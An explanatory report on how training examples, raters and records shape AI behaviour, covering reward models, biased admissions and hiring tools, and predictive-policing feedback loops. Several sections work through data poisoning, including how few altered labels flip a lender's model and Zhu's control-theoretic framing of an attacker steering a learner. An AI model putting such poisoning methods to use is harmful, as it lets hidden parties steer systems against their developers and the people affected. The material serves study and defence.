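# How learning from examples shifts control of AI behaviour from designers to data sources

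## From written rules to training examples

Machine learning builds computer systems, such as spam filters, credit-scoring models and chat assistants, by fitting them to examples instead of writing out instructions for every case. A system's developer (called the "designer" in older writing) is the organisation that builds it and decides which data to use. Developers rarely produce the examples themselves. Most come from data sources such as loan officers, paid raters, users and people who write web pages, often as a by-product of other activities. Because the examples shape how the system behaves, each data source has some influence over its behaviour. Some people hold that control of AI behaviour has therefore moved from those who design systems to those who supply the data. Others take the weaker view that data sources influence a model but its developer still decides what it may do.

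### What a rule fixes and what training fixes

A lender can write down a policy of approving any applicant whose income is at least three times the yearly repayments and who has missed no payment in two years. Once a programmer turns that policy into code, the same facts always produce the same answer, regardless of what the lender's loan officers decided in the past. If the lender dislikes a result, it can find the responsible line and rewrite it.

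The weakness of written rules is that they don't cover every situation. Turing (1950) thought it impossible to write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for traffic lights. A driver may have rules to stop at red and go at green, but a fault can light both lamps at once. Stopping seems safest, but it may cause further difficulty later. Nobody knows how to begin listing the rules for recognising a face or answering an open question.

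To train a model, the developer collects examples, each of which pairs an input (a loan application) with the output somebody gave it (approved or refused). The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A simple credit model has a few dozen of them, and a large language model has many billions. A loss function measures the model's error on each example. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded output. If the model gave the loan officer's decision a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.1; if it gave 10%, the loss is about 2.3.

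What remains is to make the total loss small. Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey of how to govern machine learning, set out the usual procedure, gradient descent. The computer draws a random batch of examples, works out which way each weight would have to move to lower the loss on that batch, and moves all of them a little:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

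Here $w$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. The developer chooses the loss, the step size and the form of the model, but training sets the weights from the examples. No single weight corresponds to the lender's sentence about income and repayments.

### The stages of training a language model

The models behind chat assistants go through this procedure several times, with different people supplying the data each time.

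Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model learns to predict the next word across a huge corpus of web pages, books and computer code. The loss is high wherever the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is the next word in it. The data sources are authors and publishers, most of whom wrote for human readers with no thought of training a model.

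A pretrained model is trained to continue text, not to answer questions or follow instructions. Later training stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant or an agent that carries out tasks. Some of the training material consists of demonstrations, which are sample exchanges written by paid writers or, increasingly, by other models to show what a good answer looks like. Post-training also uses rewards from automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests. In that case, the data source is the person who wrote the tests.

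Preference training is post-training on judgements of which answers are better. Typically, a paid rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Users who click a thumbs-up supply rougher judgements. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Raters cannot read all the answers that a model produces during training, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to score them. The reward model is fitted to the raters' choices until it tends to score the answer they preferred above the one they rejected. Developers then use its scores to train the assistant. The raters' preferences therefore affect how the assistant answers questions they never saw, through the reward model's predictions of what they would have preferred.

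Chandrasekaran and colleagues name six parties to a machine learning system: end user, model owner, model builder, data collector, adversary and a trusted arbitrator such as a regulator. The data collector gathers data to meet the owner's and builder's requirements. The list includes the people whose decisions or sentences make up the data only if they intend harm. This simplification is sensible for many purposes, but it omits most of the people whose influence this report examines.

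### Six records in ten thousand

Suppose the lender drops its written rule and fits a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, to 10,000 past decisions. Of those decisions, 100 were on applications with the same income band, debts and kind of job. Loan officers approved 55 of these applications and refused 45. The officers may have learned something at interview that they didn't record in the file, or their moods may have affected their decisions.

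The model's only input is the file, so it must treat all 100 alike. Approving everyone with this profile would differ from the officers' decisions 45 times and refusing everyone would differ 55 times, so the model that makes the fewest errors approves them all.

Changing six of the approvals (0.06% of the data) to refusals leaves 49 approvals and 51 refusals. Approving everyone with the profile would then produce 51 errors, and refusing everyone would produce 49. The error-minimising model therefore refuses every applicant with the profile, including future ones.

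Cross-entropy gives the same result. For a group in which officers approved $k$ of $n$ applications, the loss is smallest when the model predicts an approval probability of $k/n$. The six changes lower that probability only from 0.55 to 0.49, but this crosses the 0.5 cut-off, so the decision reverses for everyone in the group.

The number of altered records needed to reverse the model's decision depends on how many examples of the same kind were approved and how many were refused, not on the size of the whole data set, so 0.06% of the data is not generally enough. Had the officers approved 90 of the 100, six changes would have left 84 approvals and the model would still have approved. Reversing its decision would have taken 41 changes. With 550 approvals in a group of 1,000, it would have taken 51. Someone who can only add records, and not alter them, needs 11 new refusals to overturn the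 original 55 to 45, because each altered record both removes an approval and adds a refusal. A small source can therefore decide a close case, but even a much larger one can fail to change the decision when the other examples nearly all agree.

This arithmetic is less exact in real models, which use the same weights for every profile. Thousands of similar applications also influence those weights, so the six changed labels may have little effect, or they may also change the results for applicants who merely resemble the hundred.

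The change is also hard to detect from the model's overall accuracy. On the original 10,000 decisions, the altered model makes ten more errors (55 in this group, up from 45), which lowers its accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. Developers normally test a model on records they held back from training, but those records come from the same officers, so a good score shows that the model agrees with the officers and doesn't show whether it lends wisely.

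### Influence, control and de facto authority

A data source has influence over a system if different data from that source would have produced different behaviour. Suppose one officer made six of the 55 approvals. If she had refused those six applicants, the model would refuse everyone like them, so she has influence. A colleague who made four of the approvals has no influence on his own, because the other 51 would have been enough for the model to keep approving such applicants. But he and another officer who made four could together have changed the result. Influence in this sense works much like a vote, and several people can have it over the same outcome.

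Control also requires the ability to bring about a chosen behaviour and to correct departures from it. The retired officer chose nothing about the model. She was deciding six loans, quite possibly before anyone thought of training a classifier, and did not know that the tally for this profile was close to the cutoff. If the model now does something she would deplore, she cannot correct it.

The lender can still raise the cut-off to 0.6, so that the model refuses the group whether the estimate is 0.55 or 0.49 and the six labels no longer matter. It can also delete the hundred records, have someone re-examine them, or add a written rule that overrides the model. But someone at the lender has to notice the profile first, and the model's overall accuracy gives them little reason to look.

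De facto authority lies between the two. It means determining in practice how a system behaves without having been given the right to decide it. The officers as a group have this authority over this profile. The lender hired them to judge one application at a time, not to set policy for future applicants, but their 55 to 45 split became the policy. Their authority lasts as long as the lender leaves the result alone, which could be a long time.

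### Training data as a control input

Some sources do choose the outcome. Unlike the retired officer, a person may know the tally, want this group refused and be able to edit the records. Control theory describes that person's position rather well. In *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Zhu (2018) proposed treating a learning system as control engineers treat a furnace or an aircraft. Such a system has a state, the controller applies an input, and a function $f$, called the dynamics, gives the next state. For Zhu, the state is the model, the input is the training data, and the dynamics are the learning algorithm.

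When the learner takes in all its data at once, the controller has a single move, which is to choose the whole training set $u_0$. The problem is then

$$\min_{u_0}\; g_1(w_1) + g_0(u_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_1 = f(u_0)$$

The term $g_0$ is the cost of tampering, for instance the number of records that differ from the clean data. The term $g_1$ penalises a final model $w_1$ that misses the target, and it can be infinite if the controller insists on one particular result. Put the lender into this form, with $g_0$ counting changed labels and $g_1$ infinite unless the model refuses the group, and the minimum is six. (Studies of organised groups ask a related question about shares of the data, under the name of critical mass.)

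A learner that updates on one example at a time gives a controller more chances to intervene, because each training example is a separate input and each gradient step a separate transition. A controller who can observe the model can choose the next example based on the effect of the last one. This lets them correct departures, which is part of the definition of control. Someone who tampers with a fixed data set only once can't make such corrections, so they have to predict correctly in advance how the learner will respond.

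It is hard for an attacker to predict correctly how changed data will affect a learner. In Zhu's example of a simple classifier, the attacker knows the dynamics completely if it knows the form of the learner, the loss function and the value of one constant. Zhu acknowledges that outside such examples the dynamics are usually complex and highly nonlinear, and attackers often do not fully know them. They must then plan for the worst case or probe the system and learn from its responses. An attacker who misjudges the lender's tally and changes six labels in a group split 90 to 10 will not change any decisions.

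Zhu also notes that his equations apply equally to machine teaching, the study of how to choose examples so that a learner reaches a desired result, and he gives a case in which the defender uses them. In adversarial training, a developer looks for inputs that fool its model, labels them correctly and adds them to the training set. Zhu remarks that this resembles poisoning, since the defender is also using data to modify the model. Developer and attacker can thus both steer a model through its training data, toward different targets. The developer has more control, though, because it also picks the learning algorithm, which the attacker has to take as given. One general defence Zhu suggests is for the developer to limit how far an adversary's data can move the learner.

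### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

People were debating whether learning weakens a designer's control before any of these methods existed. At first the debate was about programmers and machines, and hardly involved data sources.

Turing proposed building a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. Rewards and punishments would be part of the teaching, but their number would limit how much information they could convey. He expected the teacher to often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computation, where the programmer aims to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. He therefore found it strange to insist that a machine can only do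 what we know how to order it to do.

None of this alarmed him. He did not discuss loss of control directly, but his account suggests that it would begin when the teacher could no longer predict the pupil's behaviour even roughly, or could no longer change what it had learned. Not knowing the pupil's inner workings would not count, since he thought this was normal for a teacher. He was hopeful that what the pupil had learned could be changed, observing that learned processes never give completely certain results, and that if they did "they could not be unlearnt".

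In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described draughts-playing machines developed at IBM. Between games, these machines reviewed the record of past play and worked out which weighting of factors best matched the games won. After 10 to 20 hours they could beat the person who had programmed them, and so, Wiener wrote, they escaped that person's "completely effective control". He did not claim that the programmer had lost all control, and he allowed that people might in principle eventually understand any machine they build.

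Wiener worried that a machine might finish its task long before anyone understood how it had done so, when criticism would be useless. Having a switch is not enough either. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signal of where his limbs are. On this view, an operator has lost control once he cannot intervene effectively in time, whether because the machine is too fast or because he doesn't have the information to know that he should. By that standard, a lender that could correct its model in an afternoon but doesn't know anything is wrong has already lost some control.

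Wiener also argued that a learning machine for nuclear war would have to train on war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the games' scoring rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points. Whoever wrote those rules would have shaped the machine's conduct in a real war, perhaps without meaning to.

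Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's draughts program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. Wiener had asked readers to reject entirely the assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. Samuel reasserted it, adding "Wiener to the contrary" (quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are either those the programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer" (from the abridged text in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He allowed one exception, the occasional malfunction, and on his account little else could count as loss of control. Learning could not, because the programmer had also written the rules for learning. This position leaves little room for what later writers call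 a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody had enough control or foresight to deserve the blame.

Samuel held to this view. In a letter and comments to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later warnings as an almost paranoid obsession and accused those who shared them of blaming the computer for human failings. He preferred Wiener's 1952 remark that the dangers of machines are those of our own stupidities and shortcomings in material form.

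Samuel's case is strongest for draughts. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that his program had learned to play better than he did in 8 or 10 hours of machine play. It started with the rules of the game, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors that might matter, whose signs and relative weights were "unknown and unspecified". Samuel did not set the weights, but he supplied the rules, the goal and the learning method, so in a reasonable sense everything the program produced followed from his choices.

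The lender's program still produces only what people put into it, but the decisive material came from the loan officers' past decisions rather than from the programmer. Samuel could answer that the lender intended to copy its officers, and that the treatment of each profile is a subsidiary intention of the kind he described. That is a good reason to hold the lender responsible for its choice of data. Yet the instruction to copy past decisions with as few errors as possible is the same whether 55 or 49 of the hundred records are labelled "approved", and the next applicant gets the loan only in the first case.

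## Past decisions as training data

Training a model on past decisions rewards it for copying the earlier decision-makers' habits, including careless or illegal ones. If loan officers used to mark down applicants from one part of town, a model that does the same will have a lower loss than one that doesn't. The model can learn this habit without anyone specifying it, even if the officers never admitted to it.

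### St George's Hospital Medical School

The mechanism is older than modern machine learning. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to screen applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school rejected three-quarters of its applicants on the written form alone and made offers to about 70% of those it interviewed, so the first screening settled most cases. Franglen wanted to save work, and he hoped a program would be more consistent than the group of assessors he belonged to.

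Franglen wrote the rules by hand, but he tuned them to match the selection panel's gradings, the same target a learning algorithm would have had. *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), describes how he studied the way staff chose candidates and modified the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's gradings. By 1982 the computer did all the initial selection.

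The program marked down women and applicants from ethnic minorities, as the panel had been doing. According to IEEE Spectrum, the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that investigated the school, found a penalty of 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw these penalties at work in November 1986. In Collier (2020), *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, he describes asking an administrator to enter one applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19, which earned an interview, to 37, which meant rejection because higher scores were worse. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties. When Collier told Franglen that the program was illegal, Franglen replied that it used to be worse.

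Lowry and Macpherson estimate that up to 60 of 2,000 applicants a year (3%) may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race. Even if 60 other people took those interviews, removing the penalties from the program would have changed the result for only 6% of applicants. Comparing the program's decisions with the panel's could therefore hardly have exposed the problem, and a fairer program would probably have matched the panel slightly less often.

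The editorial stresses that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what was already in the system. The bias did come from past decisions, but people still had to build it into the program. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth, which somebody had chosen to give it. Franglen could read and change every weight. The school also had several chances to intervene. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before its adoption and saw nothing wrong, and that when a junior administrator raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep them confidential. According to IEEE Spectrum, staff noticed the weights on name and birthplace in a later internal review. Franglen reassured them that these came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. Past selectors in effect had authority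 over new applicants for as long as their successors accepted that answer.

It isn't clear that the program made St George's discriminate more than nearby medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, though Lowry and Macpherson found this comparison more worrying than reassuring. But writing the selectors' preferences as numbers did make them much easier to prove.

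### Amazon's recruiting tool

A model trained on text can pick up such a preference without anyone writing a rule for it. In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software to score job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five unnamed people familiar with the project, describes some 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The team trained them on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms. By 2015 the company realised that the models lowered the scores of résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and of graduates of two women's colleges.

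A shortage of women in the archive doesn't by itself explain the penalty on the word "women's". Suppose 900 men and 100 women had applied, and the company had hired 90 of the men and 10 of the women. Both groups would have had a 10% success rate, so penalising the word would not have helped a model predict who was hired. If the company had hired only five of the women, the word would have predicted a higher chance of rejection. But a penalty could also arise with equal success rates if the developers rewarded résumés for resembling those of past hires, 90% of whom were men. Dastin does not report which outcome Amazon's models were trained to predict, so it is unclear how much of the bias came from recruiters' decisions and how much from the way the team set the task.

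Amazon edited the models to make them neutral toward the terms it had found. Dastin's sources said the models could still find other discriminatory ways to sort candidates. One source recalled that the models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". An engineer can remove the weight on one word fairly easily, but it is much harder to find every combination of terms, out of 50,000, that indicates an applicant's sex.

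Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of bias and partly because the models also recommended unqualified people and returned results "almost at random". The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. The archive clearly influenced the models, but it is unknown whether anyone missed out on a job as a result.

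### Police records

An admissions archive at least records the decisions that the new system is meant to make. Developers use police files as a record of crime, but the files contain only the crimes that police saw or heard about and chose to write down.

Predictive policing software uses such files to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved in it. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examined 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed this software around the time that government investigations or court-monitored agreements documented corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of them, records from the unlawful periods were available to the software. Such records can contain false entries as well as a skewed sample of real offences. The article describes New York officers planting drugs to meet arrest quotas and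 commanders talking victims out of filing complaints. Los Angeles police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, although there is no evidence confirming that these errors reached the city's prediction software.

Richardson and colleagues found the strongest evidence of actual use in Chicago. From 2012, police there had a Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their risk of being a victim or offender in a shooting or homicide. Its inputs included the number of previous arrests for violence, weapons and narcotics. Because it counted arrests rather than convictions, an arrest based on an officer's false report raised a person's score just as a valid arrest did. A federal investigation of police records from 2011 to 2016 found unconstitutional conduct that disproportionately affected Black and Latino residents, and some cases in which inaccurate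 reports had led to false arrests and convictions. When the city released the list's data, 56% of Black men under thirty in Chicago had a score.

These findings show that the list drew on tainted records, but not how much those records changed it. Measuring that would require comparing the list with the scores that lawful policing would have produced, and nobody has those scores. For the other eight jurisdictions, the article shows only that the software could have used such records.

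*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) estimated drug use across Oakland, California, without relying on police records, by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated use was fairly even, yet police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading vendor, on the arrest records, and described it as "predicting future policing, not future crime". The software would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested that both groups used drugs at roughly the same rate.

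Oakland's police did not make these forecasts. The Markup (2021), which later investigated PredPol, noted that the study involved no actual predictions. Richardson and colleagues also quote PredPol as saying it excludes drug offences because officers have so much discretion over them. The Oakland result is therefore good evidence of how the algorithm handles arrest data, but weaker evidence of what PredPol's customers received.

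### How a small difference in records can perpetuate itself

The forecasts can also alter the next batch of data. Lum and Isaac simulated this by adding 20% to the crimes observed wherever the software sent extra patrols, then feeding the new records back in. The algorithm gave steadily higher odds that most crime was in the places it had already picked.

In a simple hypothetical case, two districts, North and South, have equal amounts of crime, but police used to patrol North more, so the file lists 60 offences there and 40 in South. The department has one patrol a day, which finds and records one offence wherever it goes. If the software sends the patrol to the district with more records, the patrol goes to North on the first day and North's total rises to 61. South gets no new record, so the patrol goes to North again the next day. After 100 days the file lists 160 offences in North and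 still 40 in South, so North's share has risen from 60% to 80%, and after a year it is 91%.

Suppose instead that the software divides patrols in proportion to the records. Over 100 days, North gets about 60 patrols and South about 40. The recorded totals rise to roughly 120 and 80, so North's share is still 60%. The new data appear to confirm the old split, but they only reflect where the patrols went.

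Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this second rule as a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory. The urn starts with 60 red balls for North and 40 black balls for South. Each day someone draws a ball at random, sends the patrol to that district, puts the ball back and, if the patrol finds a crime, adds another ball of the same colour. If crime is equal in the two districts, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting counts, here Beta(60, 40). This has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.05, so North will nearly always end up with between 50% and 70% of the patrols. If the file had started with six offences for North and four for South, the mean would be the same but the standard deviation would be about 0.15, and a few lucky finds in the first weeks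 could determine the long-run split. In both cases, running the software for longer doesn't bring the patrols to the equal split that would match the crime rates.

When crime rates differ even slightly, the urn behaves more dramatically. Ensign and colleagues show that if a patrol finds crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B, B's share of the patrols eventually approaches 100%. Each visit to B is a little more likely to add a record, and each record attracts more visits. This is a result about the limit, though, and the approach can be very slow. On average the counts $n_A$ and $n_B$ grow from their starting values $n_A^0$ and $n_B^0$ so that

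$$\frac{n_B}{n_B^0} = \left(\frac{n_A}{n_A^0}\right)^{\lambda_B/\lambda_A}$$

where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the two crime rates. If each district starts with 50 records, B's share reaches 60% only when the file holds about 7,200. Larger differences matter sooner. In a simulation with Oakland data, where old records also gradually dropped out of the file, the true rates justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier of two districts. The urn sent nearly all of them there within 1,000 simulated days.

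Calls from the public weaken the loop, because residents can report a crime whether or not a patrol is nearby. In the example with equal crime, adding these calls makes the patrols settle in proportion to how often residents of each district report crime. If people in both districts report equally often, the old imbalance fades. If people in North call twice as often about the same amount of crime, North ends up with two-thirds of the patrols. The residents' calls then determine the split, instead of the old patrol records.

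A developer can also correct the loop without changing the prediction algorithm. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the offences that police discover in places they patrol often. With patrols split 60 to 40, the developer would keep 40% of the offences found in North and 60% of those found in South. Over 100 days this adds about 24 records to each district (40% of 60 and 60% of 40), and North's share starts to fall toward half. The correction assumes that officers find crime at the true rate in both places. If officers in North make arrests for conduct that they would ignore in South, the filtered data will still contain that difference.

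### A field test in Los Angeles

The main field evidence against these simulations comes from *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Brantingham and Mohler had co-written the paper that set out the algorithm used in the trial. Each day officers received a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square, without knowing whether the algorithm or a police analyst had drawn it. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, not arrests.

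The ethnic make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. About twice as many arrests took place inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analyst's, but more crime occurred there too, and the number of arrests per crime was no higher. In one division it was lower, at 8.5% in the algorithm's boxes and 14.9% in the analyst's.

This is reassuring about one use of the software. However, the trial compared the algorithm with human analysts, and Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison cannot show whether arrests under both methods were biased. The trial also could not isolate a feedback loop, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated within the same divisions and added to the same files. Brantingham and colleagues thought pessimism might be warranted if departments switched to data on arrests or discretionary offences.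 Their result is compatible with the Oakland simulation because the same algorithm can have quite different effects depending on whether its developer gives it burglary reports or drug arrests.

Whatever predictive policing software had learned from old records, city officials could still stop its use. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in spring 2020, after years of local resistance. Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland did so in January 2021.

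### Which column to predict

Developers also exert control, less obviously, by choosing what counts as the right answer. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) describes the decisions that people make before any learning starts. They define the outcome to predict, decide which cases to collect and how to label them, and choose which facts about each case the model will receive. At St George's, Franglen chose agreement with the panel as his target. He could instead have tried to predict good results in the medical course, and he could have left out surnames.

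Health care provides clear evidence that the choice of what a model is trained to predict matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. The developer had trained the software to predict each patient's future medical costs, as a stand-in for need. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software gave Black patients lower scores than their health warranted. When the researchers trained a model to predict a measure of health instead, the disparity shrank.

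A different target produced a different result, so the historical records alone did not determine the original one. The developer's choice of cost as the target did harm only because the health system had spent unequally on equally sick patients. With equal spending, cost would have been a tolerable stand-in for need. The bias thus required both unequal spending in the records and the developer's choice of target, but only the developer could remove it by changing a line of the specification.

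Past decisions can still limit the training data after a developer changes the target. If the lender stopped imitating its loan officers and trained its model on whether borrowers repaid, it would have repayment records for the 55 applicants its officers approved but none for the 45 they refused. Ensign and colleagues point out that hiring software has the same problem, because an employer sees how well someone works only after hiring them. If the officers wrongly refused a whole class of good borrowers, the repayment data contain nothing to correct the mistake. The lender could discover it only by lending to some of the people its officers used to refuse.

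## Paid raters and how their judgements are combined

Unlike the loan officers in the earlier example, paid raters know that their judgements will train a model, because a developer hires them for that purpose. Raters often disagree about which of two answers is better, but the reward model used to train the assistant gives each answer only one score. The method used to fit those scores therefore determines whose preferences prevail.

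### From comparisons to scores

The standard way to fit a reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

$P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and $e$ is about 2.718. The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points makes it 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding five points to every score would not change the probability.

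Training adjusts the reward model's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss on the raters' choices. If A and B are the only answers and 60 of 100 raters prefer A, the loss is smallest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(60/40), or about 0.4.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, which saved effort because ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI fitted the reward model to rankings for about 33,000 prompts (questions and instructions that people give a model).

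### A voting rule nobody chose

The formula treats disagreement as noise around a scale that all raters share. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when raters want different things, the fitted scores rank answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

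Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, no small change to any score can lower the loss. If raters compare every pair equally often, this means that for each answer $y$,

$$\sum_{z} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_y-r_z)}} = \sum_{z} P(y \succ z)$$

where $z$ runs over the other answers. The left side adds up the wins that the reward model predicts for $y$, and the right side adds up the wins that raters gave it. The fit therefore has to match each answer's total wins, but it need not match the result of any particular pair. Since raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins, the answer with the most wins gets the highest score.

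Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate the result with five people choosing a colour. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Counting the people who prefer each colour to each of the others gives these totals:

| | Against red | Against green | Against blue | Total wins |
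|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Red gets the highest score, although three of the five people prefer blue to red. Solving the equations puts red about 0.3 above blue, so the reward model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do. A single scale can't reproduce all three results, because if blue scored above red, it would have to beat green by more than red does, and blue beats green only three to two.

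Red is a defensible choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, while two people put blue last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over ones that a narrow majority loves, and that critics think this rewards blandness. A developer could reasonably want either kind of answer, but developers who fit a Bradley-Terry model usually haven't chosen between them. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that these training objectives amount to voting rules even when designers mean to stay neutral.

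Routine data handling can also change the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the raters' individual choices with the majority's choice before fitting the model. This results in a different rule, Copeland's, which counts the head-to-head contests each answer wins. Blue wins two and red wins one, so the assistant would learn to say blue. If the individual choices are kept, leaving green off the list would also make blue win, by three to two, while adding a second, nearly identical green would widen red's lead to 12 wins against 9. A language model usually writes the candidate answers, so the number of near-duplicates depends largely on how that model tends to phrase things.

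The theorem describes an ideal case with unlimited comparisons, where each answer can have whatever score fits best. A real reward model scores every answer with the same weights, which can cause stranger failures. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first, but the proof doesn't show how often this happens. Siththaranjan and colleagues show, however, that if disagreement is just noise, and the noise is the same for every answer, the fitted scores generally put answers in the order of their average value to raters. Whether the voting rule matters therefore depends on why raters disagree.

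### Who the raters are and how often they agree

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It chose people who did well on a test of sensitivity to different groups' preferences and ability to spot harmful answers. More than 96% of the data was in English. Raters agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and a second group that had not taken the test agreed on 77.3%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported similar rates for comparisons of summaries, with 72% agreement among raters and 73% among researchers.

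An agreement rate of 73% can arise in quite different ways. Two randomly chosen raters would agree that often if every comparison split the raters 84 to 16, or if all raters made the same choice in about 45% of comparisons and chose at random in the rest. The first pattern could mean that the same 16% of people are outvoted every time, whereas the second involves no lasting minority.

To tell these patterns apart, a developer needs several people to rate the same answers, and widely used public data sets didn't provide that. HH, a data set from the AI company Anthropic, contains about 169,000 comparisons by 115 raters, or nearly 1,500 each. PRISM, built to capture more varied opinions, has 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Both have only one rater per prompt. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released a larger set, Community Alignment,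 with 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts.

The raters behind commercial assistants may be quite different. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of reward models' bias against African American Language, notes that outsiders can learn little about who rated the answers in most reward data sets.

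Some of the disagreement is between a person's own ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores each person gave on similar prompts. The median PRISM participant gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. In PluriHarms, a newer data set, the figure was about a third. Similar prompts aren't identical, so some of these differences may have been deliberate, but differences this frequent suggest that many ratings record a passing reaction.

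Other disagreements are more principled. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) found that mental-health experts judged answers differently because they held different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile. Disagreements about summaries seem easier to resolve. The researchers in the 2020 project reached about 95% agreement on comparisons they had discussed, so much of their earlier disagreement probably came from oversights or unclear criteria.

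### What happens to minority views

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of 60% of raters preferring direct answers and 40% preferring answers with careful caveats. It argues that an assistant trained on their pooled choices will favour directness and serve the 40% poorly. How poorly depends on a setting that the developer controls. Developers usually penalise the assistant for moving too far from its behaviour before this stage of training. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of balancing that penalty against the scores:

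$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

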